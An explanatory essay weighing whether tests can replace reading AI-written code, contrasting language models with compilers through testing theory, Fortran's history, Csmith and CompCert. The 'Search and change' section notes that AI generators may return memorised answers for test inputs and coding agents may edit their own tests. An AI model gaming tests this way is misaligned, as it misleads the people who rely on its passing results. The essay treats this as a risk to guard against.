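# When Tests Can Replace Reading AI-Generated Code, and Why Compilers Are a Special Case

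## The argument from compilers, and what a test must do to replace reading

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, Python or Rust that a trained person can read. A processor runs machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for very small steps, such as fetching a value or adding two values. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. In the early decades of computing, people wrote machine code by hand, or wrote assembly language, which uses short words in place of the numbers. Hardly anyone now writes either, or reads what a compiler produces.

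Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write source code from requests in ordinary English. Most software teams have a second person read each change before it goes into use, but AI has made this practice, called code review, hard to keep up. Addy Osmani (2026) reports in *The Code Nobody Reads* that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, adds that "nobody reads eight times as much code carefully."

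Some programmers conclude that people can stop reading AI-generated code, and their favourite precedent is the compiler. Whether they are right depends on what a team can use instead of inspection, which means reading code to judge it. Mostly the team has tests, which run a program and check the result.

### The argument

In early 2023, the programmer Vivek Haldar argued in *LLMs are compilers* that a language model translates English into C++ or Java much as a compiler translates those languages into assembly. Writing assembly was once a skill, and good compilers made it irrelevant. Haldar cited a study in which Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, solved half of a set of introductory programming problems on the first attempt and 60% of the rest after changes to the wording, or about four-fifths in all. Those numbers are long out of date, but his argument depended on a forecast that language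 models would sooner or later become as reliable as compilers, after which nobody would read the code they generated.

History lends the forecast some weight, because compilers at first had a bad reputation that they partly deserved, and the complaints stopped mattering even though they had been true. Early compilers had bugs, and programmers turned to assembly as a last resort to find out why a program failed, as O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* recalls. They also took up scarce memory and produced slower code than a good programmer wrote by hand. In *The Age-old Resistance to Generated Code*, Rickard compares these complaints with the ones programmers now make about AI (it has bugs, it is slow, I am losing control) and finds that they are the same.

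An obvious objection is that a compiler gives the same output every time and a language model does not. Haldar's answer, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, makes the argument stronger. Haldar writes that engineers routinely build dependable systems out of undependable parts by using clear specifications, checks and feedback. Code suits this approach unusually well, since anyone can run it and see whether it does what they wanted. On this version of the argument, the model need not resemble a compiler. Its output can be erratic provided that something downstream catches the mistakes, so the argument now depends on how the code is tested.

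The comparison with compilers is older than ChatGPT. Loukides and Henney (2021), in *The Quality of Auto-Generated Code*, remarked that someone who compiles a C program never looks at the result, and expected a "rapid phase change" once people could trust a code model as much. In December 2025 an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits wrote *Can chatbots craft correct code?* to rebut the comparison, after hearing it from several attendees at an invitation-only AI summit in New York. By February 2026 programmers had shortened the argument to an online retort, "Do you review your compiler's output?" In September Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents, posted sixteen beliefs about the future of software, the first of which was "code review will die." Osmani, whose essay is partly a response, accepts that line-by-line reading is going away for much code but insists that a person must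 still decide what ships and answer for it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a November survey in which 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-written code. Yet 56% still inspected the changed lines when they reviewed such code, and only 38% reported relying on automated tests.

Reading code has become too slow, but that doesn't make it unnecessary. The two claims are often made together, as in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), the fullest academic statement of the case. Monperrus argues that people cannot keep pace and, under pressure, begin to rubber-stamp changes. The paper proposes having a separate AI agent review the code, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated software. But an AI that reads code still inspects it, so the proposal changes who does the reading and leaves open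 whether running the program could replace reading altogether.

Human review does not set a very high bar for tests to meet. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects; the rest shared context, taught, or suggested other approaches. People also let through the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai site, and Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them.

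### Specifications, tests and oracles

Suppose a shop asks an AI to write a small program that calculates a refund from an order and a return date.

The specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input, along with any other requirements for the program. For the shop's refund program, it might require full refunds within 30 days, half refunds up to 60, an answer within a second, and no card numbers in the log files. A test runs the program on one input, say an £80 order returned on day 10, and compares the output with the right answer, £80. Any procedure that supplies the right answer is called an oracle. The shop's oracle could be a clerk with a calculator, or the old refund program that the new one replaces.

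Nearly all testing uses a functional oracle, which checks only what a program does when it runs, not its code. The clerk and the old program both check refunds, but neither would detect card numbers piling up in a log file, which a person reading the code might notice.

A programmer who uses a compiler doesn't have to write much of the specification, because the programming language already provides it. Every serious programming language has a semantics, a set of rules that fixes what each program means, and the compiler has to preserve that meaning. If a programmer writes `x + y` and the compiled program does anything other than addition, the compiler has a bug. An English request has no such rules. Trail of Bits lists what "fix the authentication bug" leaves open: which authentication system, what counts as a bug, what "fixed" would look like, which security properties must survive, and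 what attackers the owner has in mind.

### Five conditions

Call the program p. Let V(p) be the verdict of the tests, pass or fail. Let W(p) be true if p is good enough for the people who need it, counting everything they care about; this quality, taken as a whole, is the program's fitness. The generator is whatever produces the code, whether a compiler, a search program or a language model. Inspection then adds nothing to the decision to accept a program when

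**V(p) = pass implies W(p), for every p that the generator actually produces.**

The implication runs one way only. A test that also rejects some good programs wastes effort, but lets nothing bad through.

The implication depends heavily on the last clause. If a generator produced only good programs, the implication would hold for any test, even one that passes everything. Users of a mature compiler are close to that position. They trust the compiler for other reasons, so they do not test each piece of machine code against its source. When a generator produces both good and bad programs, the tests must tell them apart. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) built this dependence on the generator into the theory. A tester never knows exactly which program is being tested, only that it belongs to some family of possible programs, so the test has to be judged against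 that family.

A pass covers only specific runs, on specific inputs, at a specific time, while W(p) covers everything users want, on every input they will supply, for as long as they use the program. We can infer W(p) from a pass only if five conditions hold.

1. **Complete specification.** The specification contains everything that matters to the users.
2. **Available verdict.** Someone or something can tell right outputs from wrong ones at bearable cost.
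3. **Coverage.** The tests also settle how the program behaves on inputs that nobody tried.
4. **Resistance to search.** The generator cannot raise its score without raising the program's quality.
5. **Stability.** The demands stay fixed while the program is in use.

If the verdicts are sound, a pass means that the program was right on the inputs tried. Coverage extends this to all inputs, so the program meets its specification. If the specification is complete, a program that meets it is good enough today, and stability means it will still be good enough when someone uses it.

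This chain doesn't include resistance to search. If the other links held for every conceivable program, resistance to search would follow from them, because no program can cheat a complete specification on every input. Real test suites are weaker, and work for the sort of program that a competent author writes without the tests in mind. The fourth condition requires the links to hold also for programs that a generator selected because they pass.

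### What to check, and who can tell

Sorting a list shows how easily tests can omit a requirement. Loukides and Henney point out that no ordinary unit test distinguishes quicksort, a fast standard method, from permutation sort, which tries one ordering after another until it finds a sorted one. A list of five items has 120 orderings, so permutation sort finishes at once and passes. A list of twenty has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a machine that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. Nobody would accept a program that slow, but the requirement for speed was never written down. Adding a time limit and some longer lists is a simple fix, but someone has to notice the gap first.

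Trail of Bits describes a more serious gap. A developer ran Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it. The tool stopped crashing, but its output was now empty. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capital letters, on a computer that treats such names as the same. The rewrite met the one-line specification that the developer and Claude were working to, "it should not crash", but that specification was misleading. The project's own unit tests failed on the new version, so the story counts for tests as well as against them.

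Even an exact source text can leave the intended behavior unclear. The same engineer asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python, and all three wrote `n + 1`. Python integers have no maximum, but in C, adding one to the largest integer has no defined result. The right translation therefore depends on what the original author expected to happen in that case, which the C code does not record.

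A test also needs a way to determine the correct output, which can be hard to find. The clerk can work out fifty refunds by hand, but not fifty thousand. The old refund program can calculate that many, but the test will then treat its mistakes as correct. For some scientific programs, no one knows the correct output.

Checks can also fail while appearing to work. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a production healthcare platform that AI agents wrote for an operator with no formal software training. She could not have read the code usefully, so she relied on tests, monitors and other agents. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and raised no alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a missing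 check could not lower the score. In all these cases, V(p) was treated as a pass although no check had returned that verdict.

Tests can themselves be tested. The operator recreated known failures and confirmed that the matching checks failed. *ProgramGym* (2026), a system that builds training tasks for coding agents, runs each candidate test twice against a reference program, then once against a dummy that produces no meaningful output. If the dummy passes, the test constrains nothing, and the system discards it. This easily catches empty tests, but it can miss a test that rejects the dummy and still accepts a subtly wrong program.

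### Coverage

The classic doubt about testing is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, still quoted by programmers, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His argument for this in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) used the example of a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A modern machine testing a billion a second would finish in about seven months, but for the 64-bit numbers now standard it would need some 10²² years. Dijkstra concluded that no one can convincingly demonstrate the circuit's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at its structure.

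Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if a function has few enough inputs, one can try them all. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that a properly structured test can demonstrate the absence of errors even when it leaves most inputs untried.

Their idea was to judge the rule for choosing tests rather than any one set of tests. In Bougé's notation, D is the set of all inputs, and OK(d) means that the program behaves correctly on input d. A test set T is a subset of D, and it succeeds if OK(t) holds for every t in T. A criterion C is a rule that some test sets satisfy, such as "the tests together run every line of the program".

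- C is **reliable** if all test sets that satisfy it agree: either every one of them succeeds or every one fails.
- C is **valid** if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies C fails.

If C is both valid and reliable, a single successful test set that satisfies C proves the program correct. Suppose T satisfies C and succeeds, but the program is wrong on some input. Because C is valid, some other test set satisfying C fails. Because C is reliable, T must then fail too. But T succeeded, so the program must be correct.

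A small example shows that a test criterion can be valid or reliable without being both. The specification asks for the square of a whole number, but the program mistakenly returns x + x. The program has only one path, so the test sets {2} and {3} both satisfy the criterion "run every path". The first succeeds, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4, but the second fails. The criterion is therefore valid but not reliable, which is why Goodenough and Gerhart warned that exercising every statement or path is usually not enough. The criterion "use only 0 and 2" is reliable, because every such test succeeds, but it is useless because none of those tests can reveal the error.

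The criterion "use any three different numbers" has both properties here, since x + x and x² agree only at 0 and 2. More generally, if the tester knows that the program computes some polynomial of degree two or less, three correct answers prove it right for every input, because two different polynomials of that kind can agree at no more than two points. Without that knowledge, three correct answers prove almost nothing. The tester cannot get the knowledge from the tests and has to get it from the program's structure or the way the generator works, so Dijkstra's point about looking inside still applies.

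*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts what became of the 1975 programme. Within a year, William Howden showed that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for all programs. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand then observed that for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties. If a criterion is not valid, the program passes every time, and that consistency makes the criterion reliable. Which property a criterion has depends on the program's faults, which the tester does not know. Researchers then turned to workable approximations.

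Most testers use one of these assumptions without naming it. They divide the inputs into groups and assume that the program handles either every input in a group correctly or every one incorrectly, so one test per group is enough. For the refund program, the groups might be returns before day 30, on day 30, between day 30 and day 60, and later. The assumption is reasonable for code that a sensible person would write, but it fails if the code contains even one odd special case, such as one for orders of exactly £99.99.

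A mathematical proof covers every input. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that would supply a proof with each program, which a small trusted checker would then verify. People would read a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code, but a requirement missing from the specification would do as much harm as before.

Where neither proof nor exhaustive testing is possible, random tests can provide a weaker guarantee, a statistical bound on the failure rate. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, one can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Rules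 of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) gives an example in which thirty samples without a failure bound the rate at 10%.

If the shop tests the refund program on 3,000 randomly chosen past returns and all 3,000 refunds are right, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 200,000 returns a year, that bound still allows up to 200 wrong refunds a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the shop would need 600,000 tests without a failure and an oracle able to judge them.

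The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the shop starts selling gift cards in March, last year's returns contain none, so the 3,000 passes are no evidence of how the code handles them. The bound also doesn't cover a fraudster who searches for an order that pays out too much, because that order isn't drawn at random.

Regulators and engineers have applied this reasoning to safety-critical software. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands, a modest target because other safety systems backed up the software. For 99% confidence, 4,603 demands without a failure are enough, and the utility agreed to run 5,000. The figure was meaningful because the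 parties accepted that the utility's simulator produced demands typical of real operation and that they could judge every response correctly. Even so, the regulator did not base its licence on the test.

### Search and change

Littlewood and Wright also noticed that a faulty system will eventually pass a test of fixed length if it is retested enough times, even without repair, so they wanted earlier failures to count against it. In their scheme, a system that initially needs to handle 4,602 demands without a failure, but fails on the 1,000th, must handle 5,635 more without a failure after it is repaired.

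Generating many candidates and keeping one that passes exploits the same loophole quickly. By the rule of three, passing 300 random tests bounds a program's failure rate at 1%. A program that fails 1% of the time passes all 300 about one time in twenty. If a language model writes a hundred such programs with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%, and that program is no more reliable than the others. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes one program, fixed before anyone draws the tests. A held-out test, meaning a second draw of 300 that the generator had no chance to optimise against, would expose the faulty program nineteen times in twenty.

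This can happen by luck. Worse, a generator that can see the tests may produce code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Ferris and Bonilla observe that coding agents may also modify their own tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by means that do not serve the test's purpose. An ordinary compiler translates without seeing its user's tests, so it has no opportunity to do this.

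Search also makes an incomplete specification more dangerous than it looks. Loukides and Henney guess, by analogy with dog breeding, that qualities nobody measures will get worse rather than come out about average. Selecting dogs for one trait has produced large dogs with bad hips and flat-faced ones that cannot breathe properly. The mechanism is plain enough, since a search for high scores will tend to drop an unmeasured quality if dropping it makes those scores easier to reach.

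A program may also need to change over time. Suppose the shop or the law changes the policy to 45 days. A programmer with a compiler edits the source and recompiles, without needing to understand the old machine code. Someone with an AI-written program can similarly change the English request and regenerate the whole program, but the new version may differ in ways that nobody asked for. Regenerating is safe only if the updated tests still meet the other four conditions. The alternative is to edit the existing code, which requires a person or an AI to understand it. Readability and organisation then matter, as Loukides and Henney say they do wherever people maintain software for years, but a functional oracle measures neither.

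### When failure is cheap

People also leave code unread because a mistake in it would do little harm, a reason unrelated to the strength of their tests.

Let q be the chance that a program that passed its tests is still not good enough, r the chance that a reader would catch the fault, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when q × r × L is greater than c. The five conditions push q to zero, but a small L can also make the product small, even if q stays high.

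Suppose someone has an AI write a script to rename 400 holiday photographs that are backed up elsewhere. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that it garbles the names, and fixing them would take half an hour, the expected loss is three minutes. Spending fifteen minutes reading the script would waste time even if the reader caught every fault. For the refund program, suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance of a fault that would cost £60,000. A reader who catches half of such faults saves £600 on average, so it is worth paying an engineer £200 to read the code.

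According to Osmani, how quickly an industry stops reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo failures the checks miss. These two factors call for different evidence. A team that has stopped reading because its tests are strong should be able to show why passing them implies that the program is good. A team that has stopped because failures are easy to undo should be able to show that it would notice a failure quickly and could reverse it. A prototype that has run unread for months without harm is evidence of the second kind, and does not support leaving payroll code unread.

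*I still care about the code*, an article on Martin Fowler's site, gives a practical way to find out which situation you are in: if you were on call for the application, at what point would you deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines that nobody had read? The answer can change while the code stays the same. For the photo script, L is half an hour on the afternoon someone wants it. If a colleague sets the script to run every night on the company's only copy of its product pictures, L is larger because a mistake could destroy them.

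## Compilers: why almost nobody reads the machine code

Some makers of safety-critical software switch off their compiler's optimisations and read the assembly it produces. This takes time, and the unoptimised programs run more slowly. Nearly everyone else trusts the compiler, and on the whole they are right to, even though every widely used compiler has bugs.

### What a compiler has to preserve

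Compilers are "complicated programs with a simple specification", as Leroy put it in *Verifying a compiler* (2011). If the compiler produces any machine code, that code has to behave as the semantics of the source program prescribes. The choice of instructions is free, and even three lines of C leave room for it:

```
unsigned y;
void bar(void)
{ y |= 255; }
```

The variable `y` is a whole number stored in four bytes, or 32 bits. In binary, 255 is eight ones, so calling `bar` uses `|=` to set every bit in the lowest byte of `y` to one and leaves the other three bytes unchanged. If `y` was 1,000, it becomes 1,023.

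A compiler for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, could translate this step by step:

```
movl  y, %eax       copy the four bytes of y into the processor
orl   $255, %eax    switch on the lowest eight bits
movl  %eax, y       copy the four bytes back
```

It could also produce a single instruction, an example that comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*:

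```
movb  $-1, y        write eight ones into the lowest byte of y
```

The short version never reads the old value of `y`, so someone comparing it with the source might suspect a mistake. Both versions are correct, because C's semantics specify only what `y` holds after the call.

Computer scientists call this requirement semantic preservation. Let S be the source program, C the compiled program, and Beh(P) the set of behaviours that a program P can show to the outside world, such as what it prints. Then, for any S that stays within the rules of the language,

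**Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S),**

which means that anything the compiled program does is something the source program allows. The source may allow several things. When a C program calls `f(a(), b())`, the compiler may run `a` or `b` first. If each prints its own name, the source allows both "ab" and "ba", and a compiled program that always prints "ba" is fine.

A miscompilation breaks the rule without warning. Yang and colleagues found a case where LLVM, one of the two main open-source compilers, used a shortcut like the one-byte write even though another instruction had changed the variable in the meantime. An optimising compiler typically analyses the code, checks that a change would be safe, and then makes it. The most common cause of the bugs the researchers found was a faulty safety check.

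### Undefined behaviour

The rule covers only source programs that follow the language's rules, which is a serious restriction in C. The 1999 edition of the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, operations for which it sets no requirements. They include following a pointer that points nowhere and, as in the Trail of Bits example, adding one to the largest integer. If a program does one of these things, the compiler is correct whatever it produces.

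C compilers may assume that a program never performs an operation whose result the language leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow. For a signed integer `x`, `x + 1 > x` is true whenever the addition has a defined result, so a compiler may replace the comparison with "true". Yang and colleagues note that compilers from Intel, GCC and LLVM all did so, even though they also calculated the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. If a programmer wrote that comparison to detect overflow, the compiler would remove the check. In Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a browser, a routine cleanup of the source code introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

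None of these are compiler bugs. The mistake is in the source, and that is where someone has to find it.

### How Fortran won programmers over

John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the first Fortran compiler, recounts in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that in 1954 most programmers were sure no automatic system could write efficient machine code. Earlier systems for "automatic programming" had given them reason to doubt it, because they slowed machines down by a factor of five or ten. Promoters had also credited these systems with almost human abilities to understand what a user needed, but anyone who looked closely found a clumsy clerical program full of exceptions.

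Backus and his colleagues thought few people would accept Fortran if it turned an ordinary scientific program into machine code that ran half as fast as a hand-written version. Their computer, the IBM 704, made it harder to compete with hand-written code. Older machines spent most of their time in slow arithmetic routines, which hid inefficiency elsewhere in the code, but the 704 did that arithmetic in hardware. So the team put its effort into optimisation and treated the design of the language as the easy part.

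At first, Backus and his colleagues did not trust their compiler's output either. In a 1978 talk, *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus recalled that the compiler often rearranged a program so thoroughly that they thought it had made an error. They studied the machine code carefully and found it was correct. Some of the changes surprised even the people who had written that part of the compiler.

IBM released Fortran in April 1957, and users reported plenty of bugs by telegram, letter and telephone. Hal Stern, a member of the team, passed each problem to whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler, and sent the corrections to every site on punched cards. IBM also gave each site a complete printed listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick, so a sceptic could read the compiler once instead of reading the machine code it produced for every program.

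Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that by late 1958 users were finding that Fortran programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, calculated that a working instruction cost it about a quarter as much with Fortran. These were IBM's figures about an IBM product, but customers could check the speed by timing their own programs.

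A 1958 report describes a survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704, over half of which used Fortran for more than half of their problems. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, writes that a 1958 survey found that the Fortran compiler had generated over half of all code running on IBM computers. In the report, the figure for code came from other reports of usage and covered only IBM 704s, of which some sixty sites had 66 between them. IBM had also made Fortran translators for a smaller machine, the 650, and 265 sites had asked for one, but Backus wrote that nobody knew how much they used it.

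The figure also counted the instructions people produced, not the code that ran, and the two could differ a lot. Five months after the release, Backus noted in a memo, *Present Status of FORTRAN* (1957), that the jobs still done without Fortran were often a few very large ones, such as nuclear reactor calculations, which took up most of the machines' running time.

Fortran still spread quickly. In the 1957 memo, 35% of the 23 sites that could use it did so for at least half of their programs, and by the following April more than half of the sites in the other survey did. Programmers who had been sure they could never give up writing machine code did so within a few years, because they could measure the speed themselves and because IBM fixed the bugs they reported.

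### Compilers still have bugs

Half a century later, Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each end by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. Several compilers translate each program, and a script runs all the versions and compares their checksums. This method, called differential testing, works without knowing the right answer beforehand. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually shows which.

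It is hard to generate random programs that have only one right answer. If a program overflowed an integer, two compilers could disagree and both be correct. Csmith therefore builds each program piece by piece, picking each piece at random from a grammar of C. It works out which variables the piece might read or change and where each pointer might point, and discards the piece if it could cause undefined behaviour. It puts arithmetic that might overflow inside a small function that checks first. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code are there to ensure that each program has only one right answer.

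The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the other main open-source compiler. GCC's developers classified 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested with Csmith crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including several compilers that companies routinely used for safety-critical devices. The commercial compilers all failed within a few hours of testing. The version of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux even miscompiled a simple function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

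Some bugs that turn up in random programs also affect ordinary software. In at least eight cases, an application developer independently ran into one of the same wrong-code bugs.

A majority vote fails if most compilers make the same mistake, and other researchers had found that programs written independently to the same specification often share errors. But Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most of the bugs are in the optimisers, which each team builds in its own way.

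All these compilers had already passed large test suites. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed suites, the main way developers test compilers, are "an inadequate mechanism for quality control". GCC's suite ran 75.13% of the lines in GCC's own source code, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.58%. The random programs found bugs largely in lines the old tests had already run, by combining features in ways nobody had thought to test. NVIDIA's *Fuzzing and Differential Testing* gives the same reason for random testing of cuda-oxide, which compiles Rust for graphics processors. It says example programs prove only "that known programs still work".

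AI has made this kind of search much easier. In January 2026 Justin Lebar, who had spent a decade working on compilers for machine learning, built a fuzzer for part of LLVM with an AI assistant and found five bugs in a few weeks. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026), originally published in May by SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, describes a second search with newer models. This one targeted ptxas, the compiler that produces the final machine code for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Lebar expected a handful of bugs, but in three days the fuzzer had found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80. Some of them probably share a cause, so the number of separate bugs is probably smaller. Quite ordinary sequences of instructions triggered many of the miscompilations.

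AI agents wrote the fuzzer, and Lebar never read any of its code. Skipping the reading was sensible here because each finding is a small program that anyone can compile and run to see the wrong result. But the agents also decided which instruction sequences were free of undefined behaviour, and a mistake there could produce a false alarm. A faulty fuzzer could also miss bugs without anyone noticing.

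When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar asked Claude to read LLVM's source code instead, with fifty agents working at a time. They reported a bug every four minutes in the part for AMD's graphics processors and almost two a minute in the part for x86, at a cost of more than $10,000 in a few hours. These reports were less serious on average and sometimes wrong. But in one of the thirty or so that Lebar had examined, LLVM split a single indivisible write to memory into two. Another task running at the same time can read the value between the two writes and get half of the old number and half of the new. A program with this fault would work nearly every time but occasionally corrupt data, and Lebar thinks fuzzing would have had great difficulty finding it. Reading the compiler's own source code, as opposed to the machine code it produces, still finds bugs that running the compiler does not.

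### Proving the compiler, or checking each translation

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Leroy, comes with a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the source. The proof establishes the rule given earlier, that for every source program S without undefined behaviour, if CompCert produces machine code C, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S). Leroy wrote both the compiler and the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains that safety properties proved about the source then also hold for the machine code.

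CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each from one precisely defined language to another, and its proof covers each pass separately. For each pass, the proof defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. For the function `bar`, two states match when `y` holds the same value in both. The proof then shows that whenever the original takes a step, the translated program can move to a matching state and produce the same output on the way. If the two programs start in matching states, they therefore keep matching for as long as they run. Combining the proofs for all the passes links the C source to the machine code.

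Optimisation complicates this because a pass may delete a step, so the original program takes a step while the translated one takes none. If that could go on indefinitely, a translated program that had stopped would count as matching an original that should run forever. So the proof also needs a quantity that decreases with every deleted step and cannot decrease forever.

Yang and colleagues ran Csmith on CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time and, as of early 2011, had found no wrong-code errors. Csmith found such errors in every other compiler they tested. They had earlier found six bugs in the part of CompCert that reads C source, which the proof did not then cover. One of these made a compiled program evaluate −1 ≤ x as false, where x could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the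 size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could produce numbers too large for the real one, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected. Leroy's team later extended the proof to cover more of the C-reading part, partly because of these reports.

A theorem of this kind also says nothing about how often the compiler succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it perfectly.

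The other approach is to check each translation after the compiler makes it, without proving the compiler itself correct. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman called this translation validation in a 1998 paper of that name. A validator tries to show that the source and the machine code behave alike on every input. For `bar`, it would represent the 32 bits of `y` as symbols, b₃₁ to b₀, and work through both translations without giving the symbols values. Each translation leaves b₃₁ to b₈ unchanged and sets the last eight bits to one. The resulting expressions are identical, so the translations agree for all 4.3 billion possible values of `y`, and none of those values has to be tested. Loops and pointers make the task much harder, and no validator can settle every case.

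A validator rejects any translation it cannot show to be correct, even if the translation happens to be right. The result may be slower code or a failed compilation, but no wrong code gets through. If someone proves the validator itself correct, as Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy did for two kinds of optimisation in 2008 and 2009, then whatever produces the code need not be trusted, and could even be a buggy compiler or a language model. The method does require a source program with an exact meaning to compare the output with. Yang and colleagues remarked in 2011 that verified compilers would be largely unnecessary if such checks worked on large programs, which at the time they did not.

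### What people trust instead

Few programmers use a verified compiler, and ordinary builds do not include translation validation, so programmers' trust in GCC or LLVM has to come from something else.

Much of a compiler's reliability comes from having many users. If a fault affects one compilation in ten million, a team that compiles a thousand times a day would encounter it about once in 27 years. But if a million programmers each compile ten times a day, one of them will encounter it about once a day, and one good report can lead to a repair for all of them. A program that an AI wrote for a single company has only that company's users to find its faults.

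The same source, compiler version and settings also normally give the same machine code, so a developer can reproduce a compiler fault and cut the program that triggers it down to a few lines. Yang and colleagues had to shorten the program for every miscompilation they reported, because compiler developers ignore reports based on huge random programs.

In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) accepts that all the major compilers have bugs, but argues that their developers can find the fault in the compiler's source, repair it, and add a test that will fail if it returns. A production compiler is therefore as much the product of a community with standards and habits as it is a piece of code. Nobody can repair a language model this way, because nobody can trace a bad output to particular values among its billions of parameters and correct them.

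The argument is strongest against people who would keep only their English requests and regenerate the program each time. A team that keeps the code a model wrote can repair it and add a test, and the repair lasts even if the model makes the same mistake in the next program. But to find the fault, someone, or some AI, has to read the code, which the comparison with compilers was supposed to make unnecessary.

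People who use a C compiler still read and maintain the C source. The language's rules define what that source means, and each build replaces the machine code. If a team generates C from English and reads neither the C nor the machine code, it has no exact text of the program that a person understands.

These safeguards work against accidents, but someone could also sabotage a compiler on purpose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). C compilers are usually written in C, and an older version compiles the new one. Thompson had planted two pieces of code in such a compiler. The first inserted a secret password when the compiler compiled the program that checks passwords at login. The second inserted both pieces into the new compiler when the compiler compiled its own source. An attacker could then delete both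 from the source, and every new compiler would still contain them, although anyone who read the source of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong.

Random testing would almost certainly miss this, because random programs do not resemble the login program. A million users would not report it either, because none of them would type the secret password. David Wheeler later worked out a defence for some cases. The tester builds the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the source again, and checks whether the final machine code matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. This works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trick.

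### Compilers and the five conditions

Compilers best meet the second condition, that there is a way to tell whether the output is correct. The language's semantics define what a program should do, and running the same program through a second compiler provides a quick, independent check. When the two disagree, it can still be hard to tell whether the cause is a compiler bug or undefined behaviour in the source. Csmith is so large because it has to generate test programs that avoid undefined behaviour.

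Coverage is weaker because, although a proof like CompCert's applies to every program, a fixed test suite does not, and wide use mainly tests the kinds of code people already compile. Yang and colleagues warn that programmers who use unusual settings, write operating systems or generate their code automatically can run into bugs quite often.

A compiler can't search for output that passes its users' tests, because it has no access to them, but its developers can tune it to public benchmarks. In the discussion under *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?*, a 2026 forum post, one commenter describes code in LLVM that recognises a common way of counting the ones in a binary number and replaces it with a single instruction. The commenter had considered making LLVM recognise another version because a popular benchmark uses that version, and called the idea "slightly sketchy".

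When users want something different, programmers edit the source and recompile, so the main risk to stability comes from updates to the compiler itself. A program with hidden undefined behaviour can work for years and then break when a new compiler version optimises more aggressively, even though that version is correct.

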